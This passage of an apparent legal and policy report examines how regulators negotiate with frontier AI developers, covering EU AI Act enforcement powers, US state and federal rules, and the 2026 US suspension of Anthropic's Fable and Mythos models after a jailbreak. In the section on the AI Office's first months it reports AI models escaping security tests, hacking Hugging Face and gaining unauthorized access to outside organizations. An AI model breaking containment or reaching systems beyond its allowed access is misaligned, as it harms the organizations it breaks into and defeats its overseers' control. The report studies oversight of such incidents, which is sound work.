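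Kenneth Hayne thought ASIC's settlements created too little law, the reverse of Turk's complaint. Both can be right, because an industry can learn what to avoid from twenty large settlements on one legal theory, but not from a single vague undertaking. In either case, it would help if the regulator published its legal reasoning with the deal, so that other firms could follow it or prepare to contest it.

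Turk thinks closer court review is the wrong remedy because a judge sees only one settlement at a time, while the policy emerges from the series. He would have a central body, such as the White House office that reviews new rules, examine the whole enforcement campaign. But this would give the president's staff a say in which firms an agency pursues. Politicians can easily use settlements to extract favors, so the office should probably review only the legal theory, without seeing the firms' names.

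### Safeguards and their cost in time

| Safeguard | Objection it answers | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|
| Published facts and reasons | The public learns no facts; similar firms get different terms; agencies make hidden rules | Longer talks over the wording |
| Hearing for affected people | Victims and competitors have no voice | 60 days in US antitrust cases; at least a month for EU commitments |
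| Approval by a separate panel | Similar firms get different terms | Probably days or weeks, if the panel follows the talks |
| Court review | The public learns no facts; the terms may be too weak | Five months for Bank of America; almost three years for Citigroup, mostly because of the appeal |
| Fixed penalty scale | Similar firms get different terms | None; it shortens the talks |

None of these is much help to an adviser who can't afford a trial. Court review helps most, but a judge who can check only the procedure won't notice when a weak case ended in a full penalty. A tribunal that hears small cases quickly and cheaply would help more.

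Publishing facts and reasons answers more of the objections than any other safeguard, and probably takes less time than holding a hearing or involving a court. It still takes some time, because firms fight over each sentence that investors might later use against them. The FCA publishes both in every settled case, though it also requires firms to promise not to dispute the findings. The SEC has just stopped requiring that kind of promise.

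The delays matter less if the remedy comes first, as when Macquarie repaid its investors six months before a judge declared that it had broken the law. This sequence suits refunds, since a judge who finds them too small can add to them later. It is riskier when the firm has promised to change how it operates, because the firm may spend months making the wrong changes before anyone reviews the terms.

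## Which out-of-court powers apply to frontier AI developers?

Neither the European Union nor the United States licenses frontier AI developers the way the FCA licenses investment firms, so their regulators have no license to revoke. The EU has the fullest set of other powers. Under its 2024 AI Act, the European Commission can question a developer, test and restrict its models, and fine the company. The developer can end a case by making binding promises. American states have narrower powers that depend on lawsuits, and the main federal proposals would work quite differently from the EU's law.

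### Who has to comply, and from when

The Commission enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models through its AI Office. Every provider of such a model must document it, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must also assess and reduce large-scale dangers, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

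These duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for another year. EUbusiness reported that the AI Office planned to spend that year working closely with providers, especially those that adopted a voluntary code of practice. Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers, calls the approach "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It resembled the base of the enforcement pyramid, except that the AI Office had no tougher measures to threaten providers with until the year was over.

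Models put on the EU market before August 2, 2025 get extra time, and their providers have until August 2, 2027 to make them comply. This extension covers GPT-4, released in 2023, but not Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June 2026. Since developers replace their best models every few months, it covers few of the models that regulators worry about most.

### The four articles

| Power | What the Commission can do | When it can do it |
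|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | Require documents and answers by a deadline | To check whether the provider is complying |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model, or appoint experts to test it | If the answers aren't enough, or to investigate a systemic risk |
| Measures (Article 93) | Require compliance or safety measures; restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Where "necessary and appropriate"; for safety measures, only after an evaluation has raised a serious concern |
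| Fine (Article 101) | Take up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | If the provider broke the rules or obstructed the Commission, deliberately or negligently |

An information request must state its legal basis, its purpose and the fines for misleading answers, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. A panel of independent scientists can also ask the Commission to send one. The AI Office titled its first requests "Simple request for information", but a model provider can be fined just for failing to comply. Providers of some other AI systems can ignore a simple request, as a legal briefing on Mondaq explains. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer quoted by The Next Web, says that misleading answers and blocked evaluations can also lead to fines on their own.

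The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on August 10, sets out how evaluations work. The Commission can ask for the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its source code, the computers it runs on, and every level of access that the provider's employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, so that the provider can't use the logs to prepare for the test.

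The Commission chooses any outside experts, which avoids the main flaw of the American foreclosure reviews, where the mortgage companies picked the consultants who checked their work. When appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contract the expert has had with an AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. It can still appoint someone who has had one, and may often be tempted to, since many of the people who can test a frontier model have recently worked for a company that builds one.

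Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can directly require a provider to meet the documentation and copyright duties that apply to every model, but that clause does not cover the extra safety duties. To require a specific safety measure, the Commission must first evaluate the model and find "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. The clause on restricting or recalling the model has no such condition. A literal reader could conclude that the Commission needs less evidence to take a model off the market than to make its provider add a safeguard. Courts would probably resist that reading, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

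The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the limits on fines. Suppose a developer has a worldwide turnover of €50 billion.

- Three percent of €50 billion is **€1.5 billion**. The €15 million limit would be the higher one only if the company's turnover were below €500 million.
- The maximum fine is therefore about **11 days** of turnover.
- If the company makes a fifth of its sales in the EU, or €10 billion a year, an order to withdraw all its models there would cost it €1.5 billion in sales after about **55 days**.

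The one-fifth share is invented, and lost sales overstate lost profit because the company would save on computing. Still, a recall lasting most of a year would cost such a company far more than the largest possible fine. The power in Article 93 is therefore the Commission's strongest fallback, as long as developers believe that the Commission would use it against products that European businesses depend on.

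### The negotiated route

The AI Office may start a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it sends an information request or requires a measure. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments during the dialogue to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. Article 93 doesn't require the Commission to establish a breach first.

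This resembles the commitments that the Commission has long accepted in antitrust cases, but it covers only measures against systemic risk. A provider accused of breaking the copyright rules therefore can't end the case this way, though it could still fix the problem and hope that the Commission drops the case.

The AI version also seems weaker when a firm breaks its word. In an antitrust case, the Commission can fine a firm simply for breaking a commitment, as it did with Microsoft. Article 101 lists four grounds for a fine, including failure to comply with a measure the Commission requested, but it doesn't mention broken commitments. The Implementing Regulation lets the Commission reopen proceedings when a provider doesn't respect its commitments, but the Commission might then have to prove the original breach, which a settlement is supposed to avoid. It could argue that a binding commitment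 counts as a requested measure or that breaking one infringes the Act. No court has ruled on either argument, so for now the Commission would be wise to pair important commitments with a formal request for the same measures, since it can clearly fine a firm for ignoring a request.

A provider gets less from the deal too. The Commission can also reopen a case if the provider gave it incomplete information, if the measures it requested don't work, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. That last ground makes sense because the technology changes so fast that a commitment designed for one model may be useless for its successor. But a firm settles largely to get a release, and it will offer less for one that ends when the risk changes. The provider also can't be sure of avoiding a fine. Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments into account when it sets the amount,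 which implies that it may sometimes accept commitments and still impose a fine.

Outsiders have little say in this process. In antitrust cases they get at least a month to comment, but neither Article 93 nor the Implementing Regulation gives them that here. A business that builds on someone else's model can file a complaint, and the Commission must hear its views before closing a case that began with one. People whose systems a model has broken into, or who fear a break-in, have no such right.

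The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. An invitation to a structured dialogue restarts that period, up to a total of ten years plus any time spent in court. A developer therefore can't escape a fine by prolonging the talks, although it may still gain from the delay if it can keep selling the model in the meantime.

### Stopping a model before the case is decided

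If talks fail, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings before it can impose a fine. The provider can then see the evidence and has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The FCA gives firms 28 days to decide whether to settle, and by then they normally know the main evidence against them. An AI provider can't see the Commission's file until it receives the preliminary findings, so if it settles during an early dialogue, it has less information than a firm settling with the FCA normally has.

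In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures under the Implementing Regulation even before it formally opens proceedings. These are temporary orders that take effect before the case is decided, and they can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission must show that the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It must also show a prima facie infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach.

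Under the second condition, the Commission has no basis for an interim order if a model is dangerous but its provider hasn't broken a rule. An order also concerns the model's place on the market, so it wouldn't necessarily stop a developer from running the model in its own tests, where this year's most serious known incidents began.

A provider might also argue that Parliament and the member states never gave the Commission the power to order interim measures, and that the Commission gave itself that power in the Implementing Regulation. The Commission adopted the regulation to fill in the details of evaluations and fines, and the Act's four articles on those subjects don't mention interim measures. The Commission's best answer is probably that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, so the regulation only sets out how it may do so quickly.

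### The first four months

The AI Office first used its powers on August 24, 2026, three weeks after they took effect, when it sent its first information requests to AI companies (Mätzler). Mondaq's briefing gives the date as August 29, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on August 26 that more than 30 companies had already been sent requests. The August 29 date probably comes from a LinkedIn post about the requests that weekend by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice president responsible for technology (AFP, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

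Virkkunen later said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models got questions about safety and about 20 got questions about copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko*. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms. Mondaq reports that the copyright questions went to companies that hadn't published a training-data summary and hadn't joined the AI Office's informal talks. The AI Office did roughly what Ayres and Braithwaite recommend by saving its formal powers for companies that had ignored persuasion.

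The harder cases concern safety. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during tests. According to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on a Euronews report, both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The scientific panel contributed questions after a special meeting on October 9. The AI Office asked for every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

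In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited anonymous sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson would say only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission has not announced any fine, recall, interim measure or binding commitment under these rules.

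Both cases depend on whether the Act covers testing. It exempts research, testing and development on a model before release, and some lawyers conclude that a model that escapes from a test is outside the law. The Commission has two possible answers. One official told reporters that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). The other answer, suggested by Bloomberg's sources, is that the escapes could count as a failure of risk assessment. This second argument looks stronger if the developer already has a systemic-risk model on the market, because the Act requires providers of such models to assess risks that may come from development as well as use. It would be weaker for an unreleased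 model, which the exemption describes most directly.

The dispute matters for bargaining because large cases are harder to settle when the law is uncertain. If the possible fine is €300 million and the two sides' legal costs total €15 million, no deal is possible under the earlier model once the Commission rates its chance of winning more than 5 percentage points higher than the firm does. The Commission and a developer could easily be 30 points apart on a question that no court has answered. They could still agree on commitments if the developer would have made the changes anyway and cares more about avoiding a public finding than about the money.

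The size of the AI Office also affects how seriously developers take it. Agence Europe reports that about 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety before its enforcement powers took effect. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Political pressure may matter more. The Next Web reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law. Bloomberg expects that formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic could add to the tension. Tariffs would fall on European exporters that have nothing to do with AI, so a developer might reasonably doubt that the Commission would go as far as a recall.

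### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, and must sue to get them. They can reach $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also relies on lawsuits by the attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and adds annual independent audits from 2028.

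In California and New York, then, a developer that doesn't settle owes nothing until the attorney general wins in court. The FCC has been in a similar position since the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling, but it must persuade the Justice Department to sue, while an attorney general can decide to sue alone. The parties could settle before a lawsuit is filed, through a private agreement, or afterward, through a judgment whose terms both sides have accepted.

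The amounts are small enough to distort the bargaining. This example keeps the first example's assumptions of a 60 percent chance of winning and trial costs of $2 million for the firm and $1 million for the state.

- For one violation at $1 million, the state would expect to win $0.6 million and spend $1 million, so a trial would **lose it $0.4 million**. The firm would pay up to $2.6 million to avoid one, almost entirely to save on lawyers.
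- For ten violations, the maximum is $10 million, and the range is the familiar **$5 million to $8 million**.

An attorney general may sue at a loss to make a point, and a developer that has built its reputation on safety might pay well over $1 million to avoid a public lawsuit over its safety. But as with OSHA at Texas City, the penalty will depend heavily on how the state counts violations. A developer that breaks its own framework for 30 days may have committed one violation or 30. Neither penalty would matter much to a company with billions in revenue, and SB 53 doesn't let any official take a model off the market.

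### Federal proposals

The federal government has already acted against AI models, even though it has no dedicated AI law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend two models on national security grounds, according to the company's statement in The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk' after US AI order* (2026). The government's main voluntary arrangement, a White House accord that six AI companies signed in September, has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026).

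The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte, would give the Commerce Department a permanent role. A new under secretary for AI security would write the rules, and private "independent verification organizations" licensed by the department would assess the largest developers, defined as companies that had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. Smaller frontier developers would still have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year.

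The department must revoke a verifier's license if a model the verifier approved turns out to be too risky, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. Verifiers would therefore want to put their objections in writing. At the New York Fed, by contrast, examiners' objections could disappear before anyone outside the team saw them. Most of the negotiation over safety would then take place between a developer and its verifier, with the department reading the reports. A verifier that recommends every conceivable fix to protect itself could make those reports much less useful.

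Under the bill, a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes. A developer can therefore justify more risk by making its model look more valuable. The EU's safety duties have no such formula, and the Commission doesn't have to weigh a model's benefits to show that a provider broke the rules.

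Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress, which Politico published in October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would need no license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The model would stay available until a judge ruled, whereas in the EU the Commission can issue an interim order itself and the developer has to go to court to remove it. A judge could act within days in an obvious emergency, but an agency may not be able to prove that a catastrophe is imminent until it is too late to prevent it.

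The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording wasn't precise enough and that it would rewrite it. Depending on the new wording, New York and Illinois could lose some of their powers soon after those powers take effect.

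## What has happened when governments negotiated with AI developers?

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models, using a 2018 export law that Congress hadn't written with chatbots in mind. Eighteen days later, the government let Anthropic bring them back in return for promises. No court ruled on the order, and the Commerce Department didn't publish its reasons. It is still the best-documented case of a government bargaining with a frontier AI developer, because the letters leaked and people on both sides talked to reporters.

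### Eighteen days in June

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable was for the public and had safeguards against dangerous hacking requests. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted organizations for defending their own systems.

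Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

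On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model voluntarily. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model (Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026)). But a person close to Anthropic told Axios that the government had known about the release in advance and hadn't objected. Another told Herrera and Nolan that the demand came without warning, and Commerce gave the company 90 minutes. Both sides' accounts could be true, because Anthropic probably couldn't have repaired a safeguard in 90 minutes, and keeping the model online would have looked like a refusal.

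The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic now needed a license before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model anywhere in the world. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it would comply but disagreed that a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

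Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday. By Tuesday the talks had stalled, reportedly because officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible. The two sides then spent the rest of the month going through Amazon's findings together. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

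On June 26 Lutnick let more than 100 US institutions use Mythos again (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). He withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned to the public the next day.

### What Anthropic promised

In the June 30 letter, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had promised to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity. He kept the right to reimpose the license requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", as quoted in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by the law firm Spencer Fane. The firm represented a customer that sued over the order, so it isn't neutral, but it is right that the letter sets no criteria for bringing the controls back and gives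 Anthropic no hearing or appeal.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company will give government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. Anthropic will also tell officials about significant jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

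These promises are much looser than BP's 2010 agreement with OSHA. Anthropic didn't say how much computing power it would provide or how early testers would get access, and no outside verifier reports on whether it is keeping them. The government relies instead on the threat to switch the models off again, which is strong but hard to use proportionately. Commerce could hardly take a product away from millions of people because Anthropic reported one jailbreak a week late.

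### The legal theory

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a license for certain exports. The department has often used such letters to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. This time it relied on two provisions. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and an export control expert cited by Dawn said the department had never used it before. The other covers items that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

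To apply these provisions to a chatbot, the department had to make three assumptions. The arguments in the table draw on Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) and an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

| Assumption | Argument for it | Argument against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model is "technology" under export law | Its answers could contain information that people need to build controlled hacking tools | Lutnick's letter named no controlled item that the models help anyone build |
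| Using the model over the internet counts as "releasing" it | Foreign rivals can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting its answers | Users never see the model's weights or code, and the department has advised since 2009 that remote use of cloud software isn't an export |
| A risk from a few countries justifies a worldwide rule | Users can easily hide where they are | The provision covers military intelligence users in listed countries, not everyone abroad |

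A "release" to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, which is how the order reached Anthropic's foreign engineers. This theory is fairly strong for employees who work directly with the weights but much weaker for ordinary users. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

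Lawyers disagree about how weak the legal authority is. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein called it plausible, though he wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan a few days later that it was on "very shaky legal ground". In November the department's export bureau issued a rule claiming power over foreign companies' remote use of advanced chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had earlier advised the opposite and had backed the House bill, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. A court that accepted the chip rule might be more willing to accept the Anthropic order, but renting a computer is a different service from asking a model questions.

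No court ruled on the department's legal theory. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 but dropped the case once the models were available again (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). Kenneth Hayne complained that ASIC's settlements left nobody sure what the law was, and this settlement has the same problem. The department can threaten another developer with the same theory, and neither side knows how a judge would rule.

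### Why a strong legal case was little help

A firm that contests an OSHA or FCA penalty keeps its money until the case ends, whereas Anthropic lost its product within hours and would have gone without it while a court considered the matter.

Suppose that the suspended models earn $10 million a day, that a court would need 40 days to strike down the order, and that the company is certain to win.

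- If it fights, it loses 40 × 10 = **$400 million**.
- If it settles on day 18, it loses 18 × 10 = **$180 million**, plus whatever its promises cost.

The company is better off settling as long as the promises cost less than $220 million, even though it legally owes nothing. If it might lose in court, it would accept costlier promises. These figures are invented, and a judge can sometimes suspend an order within days. Anthropic could also have sued while it negotiated, as it had already done in a separate dispute with the Pentagon. But it needed a quick answer from the department it would have been suing, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

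The delay was also hurting the government. Rozenshtein expected a long ban to shake confidence in the American AI industry, and some European lawmakers were already calling Washington's power a "kill switch" and citing it as a reason for Europe to build its own AI (Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). These pressures probably help explain why officials dropped their reported demand for a safeguard that nobody could bypass.

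### The missing reasons

The government published neither the order nor the legal basis for it, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) pointed out at the time. That is normal for an "is informed" letter, but such letters usually affect a few shipments and not the public. In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence, without giving details. Other explanations came through the press:

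- Sacks said that the jailbreak gave people access to a cyberweapon.
- An administration official said that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, perhaps for a few weeks (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)).
- A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that the White House suspected a China-linked group of having gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised this when they discussed the jailbreak.

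These reasons call for different remedies. A better classifier would address Sacks's concern, but it would do nothing about the government's own defenses, which only time and money could fix, or about spies among Mythos's trusted users. A company that doesn't know which reason is the real one can't tell what to offer. Fable came back after Anthropic fixed the jailbreak, which suggests that the jailbreak was the main concern, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that it wasn't clear what had changed officials' minds.

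A House committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export bureau, about this in July. He said that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but the bureau doesn't need their approval to send a letter requiring a license. A license application can therefore get a more careful review than the decision to require the license did.

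Kessler denied that the order rested on a phone call and said it reflected the department's evaluation of the risks. He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation makes such assessments. Anthropic says the center's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were, in the company's words, "extraordinarily strong". The researchers may have reached that view after the order, but if they already held it on June 12, the department overrode its own experts or didn't wait for them.

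### For and against the order

On June 12, officials couldn't know whether Amazon had found an isolated gap or the first of many. Anthropic had said that models of this class were too dangerous for general release without safeguards, and days earlier Amodei had argued in an essay that the government should have the power to block dangerous models. Losing Fable for a few weeks would be a nuisance that the government could end at any time, while an attack on a bank or a power grid might do permanent damage.

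Officials also had some reason to distrust Anthropic. They had approved a list of 111 organizations to get access to an earlier version of Mythos, and Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of links to China, according to a Washington Post report described by Herrera and Nolan. A person close to Anthropic said it promptly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. A senior official later blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" (Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

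The main weakness in this case is that the jailbreak seems to have been minor. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including some from rivals, could do everything described in Amazon's report. More than 80 security executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed a letter supporting the company (iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). The signatories had an interest in getting the model back, but they would also have to deal with any attacks.

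Criticism came from across the political spectrum. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, asked why OpenAI's GPT-5.5 faced no controls if the same technique worked on it. It also warned that other countries would now see reliance on American AI as a liability. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) accepts that the order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but objects to the secrecy. The center argues that if nobody publishes the rules, a president could give one party's campaign early access to the best models and deny it to the other's. It wants Congress to let the government restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

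In the House committee, Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the export bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler answered that more regulation didn't necessarily mean more national security.

Some critics suspect the June order against Anthropic was revenge. In February the Pentagon had labeled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Sacks denies any connection. Terms unrelated to the alleged breach are one sign that politicians are misusing an agency, but everything Anthropic promised concerned security. That weakens the suspicion, though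 it doesn't explain why the government acted against only one company.

### GPT-5.6

In late June two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, then asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch. OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it released GPT-5.6 to a small group whose names it had shared with officials. The company said it didn't want this process to become the norm, but that it was the quickest way to a wider release (OpenAI). The administration cleared the model in early July, and OpenAI released it to everyone on July 9 (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026)).

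The restriction lasted 13 days and involved no order. It harmed OpenAI less than the suspension had harmed Anthropic, because nobody had yet built a business on GPT-5.6. The government's leverage came mostly from its action against Anthropic two weeks earlier. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process in the president's June 2 executive order. Under that process, developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. The executive order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, but when Lutnick lifted the controls on Fable, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it.

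The process is even less open than the Anthropic settlement. The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August and declined to publish it, so outsiders can't tell what OpenAI had to show before the government cleared GPT-5.6, or whether the next developer will have to show the same.

### Four smaller cases

Other authorities have bargained with AI developers using more ordinary powers.

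| Case | Authority's leverage | Time taken | What it published | Did the terms last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | An order to stop using Italians' data, and a possible fine | Four weeks to restore the service; almost 21 months to fine OpenAI | The order, its demands and the fine | ChatGPT stayed available; a court reportedly annulled the fine |
| Grok in Ireland | An urgent application to the High Court | About a month | Press releases summarizing the terms | Yes, but they cover less than three months of posts |
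| OpenAI's restructuring | The power to sue over a charity's assets | Ten months from OpenAI's announcement | Delaware's statement and California's agreement | Too early to judge |
| Rytr in the US | A case before the Federal Trade Commission | Three months from proposed to final order | The complaint and the order | No, the commission canceled them after a year |

On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced an emergency order that barred OpenAI from processing Italians' personal data. The authority objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training ChatGPT on that data and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. Within two weeks the authority published a list of requirements, such as explaining how the company used people's data, letting them object, and asking users to confirm their age. OpenAI met enough of these demands to bring the service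 back on April 28.

This resembled the Anthropic case on a smaller scale, since a suspension brought quick changes, but here OpenAI, its customers and the courts could all read what the authority wanted. The authority's slower sanction, a €15 million fine in December 2024, achieved less. OpenAI said the fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue for the period. A court in Rome suspended it in March 2025 and reportedly annulled it a year later.

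The Grok case was about training data too. In May 2024 the social network X began using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, a chatbot made by its sister company xAI. Many users found out only in late July that a default setting allowed this. Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises X for the EU because the company's European headquarters is in Dublin. In early August the commission went to the High Court, using an emergency power for the first time. Within days X agreed to suspend the practice. On September 4 it made that commitment permanent, and the regulator dropped the case.

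X paid nothing, and no judge decided whether the training was legal. The undertaking covered only posts that X had collected between May 7 and August 1, so it left open what the company could do with later ones. In April 2025 the regulator opened a formal inquiry into X's use of Europeans' posts to train Grok. The first deal was quick partly because it avoided the question of whether the training was legal, which the inquiry now has to answer.

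The attorneys general of Delaware and California had a different kind of leverage, because OpenAI needed their cooperation. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board controlled its business. In December 2024 the company proposed a restructuring that would end that control. State attorneys general supervise charities, and either of them could have sued to block the plan. Even a lawsuit that OpenAI won might have been expensive, because the Japanese investment group SoftBank could reportedly halve a planned $40 billion investment if the restructuring wasn't finished by the end of 2025.

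In May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. In October, the attorneys general announced that they wouldn't object to the revised plan, on several conditions. The nonprofit appoints and removes the company's directors, who must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, on questions of safety and security. A safety committee of the nonprofit can stop a model's release. OpenAI must also warn the attorneys general before it makes significant changes to its governance.

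These terms are the most ambitious of the four cases and the only ones that deal with whether a model is safe to release. But the committee belongs to OpenAI's nonprofit, and outsiders can't easily see whether it has ever used its power or should have. If the attorneys general thought it was failing, they would have to go to court, and their expertise is in charity law, not AI.

Rytr, a small company, sold an AI writing assistant with a feature for generating customer reviews. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, alleged that the feature invented details users had not supplied, and that some subscribers had used it to produce thousands of reviews. In September 2024 Rytr agreed to a consent order that imposed no fine but barred it from selling any service for generating reviews. The commissioners approved the order by three votes to two. Andrew Ferguson,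 one of the dissenters, argued that the FTC was punishing a company for a tool that customers might misuse, without showing that any fake review had misled anyone.

Ferguson became the FTC's chairman in January 2025. That July the Trump administration used its AI plan to direct the agency to review its past orders for any that unduly burdened AI innovation. In December the FTC set the Rytr order aside, concluding that the original complaint hadn't shown a violation of the law. The order had lasted one year, when orders like it normally last 20. No court tested the complaint, because Rytr settled in 2024, and no court tested the decision to set the order aside. A firm that expects a friendlier regulator soon therefore has an extra reason to settle, because it may not have to keep its promises for long.

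## Could negotiated enforcement control an AI developer in time?

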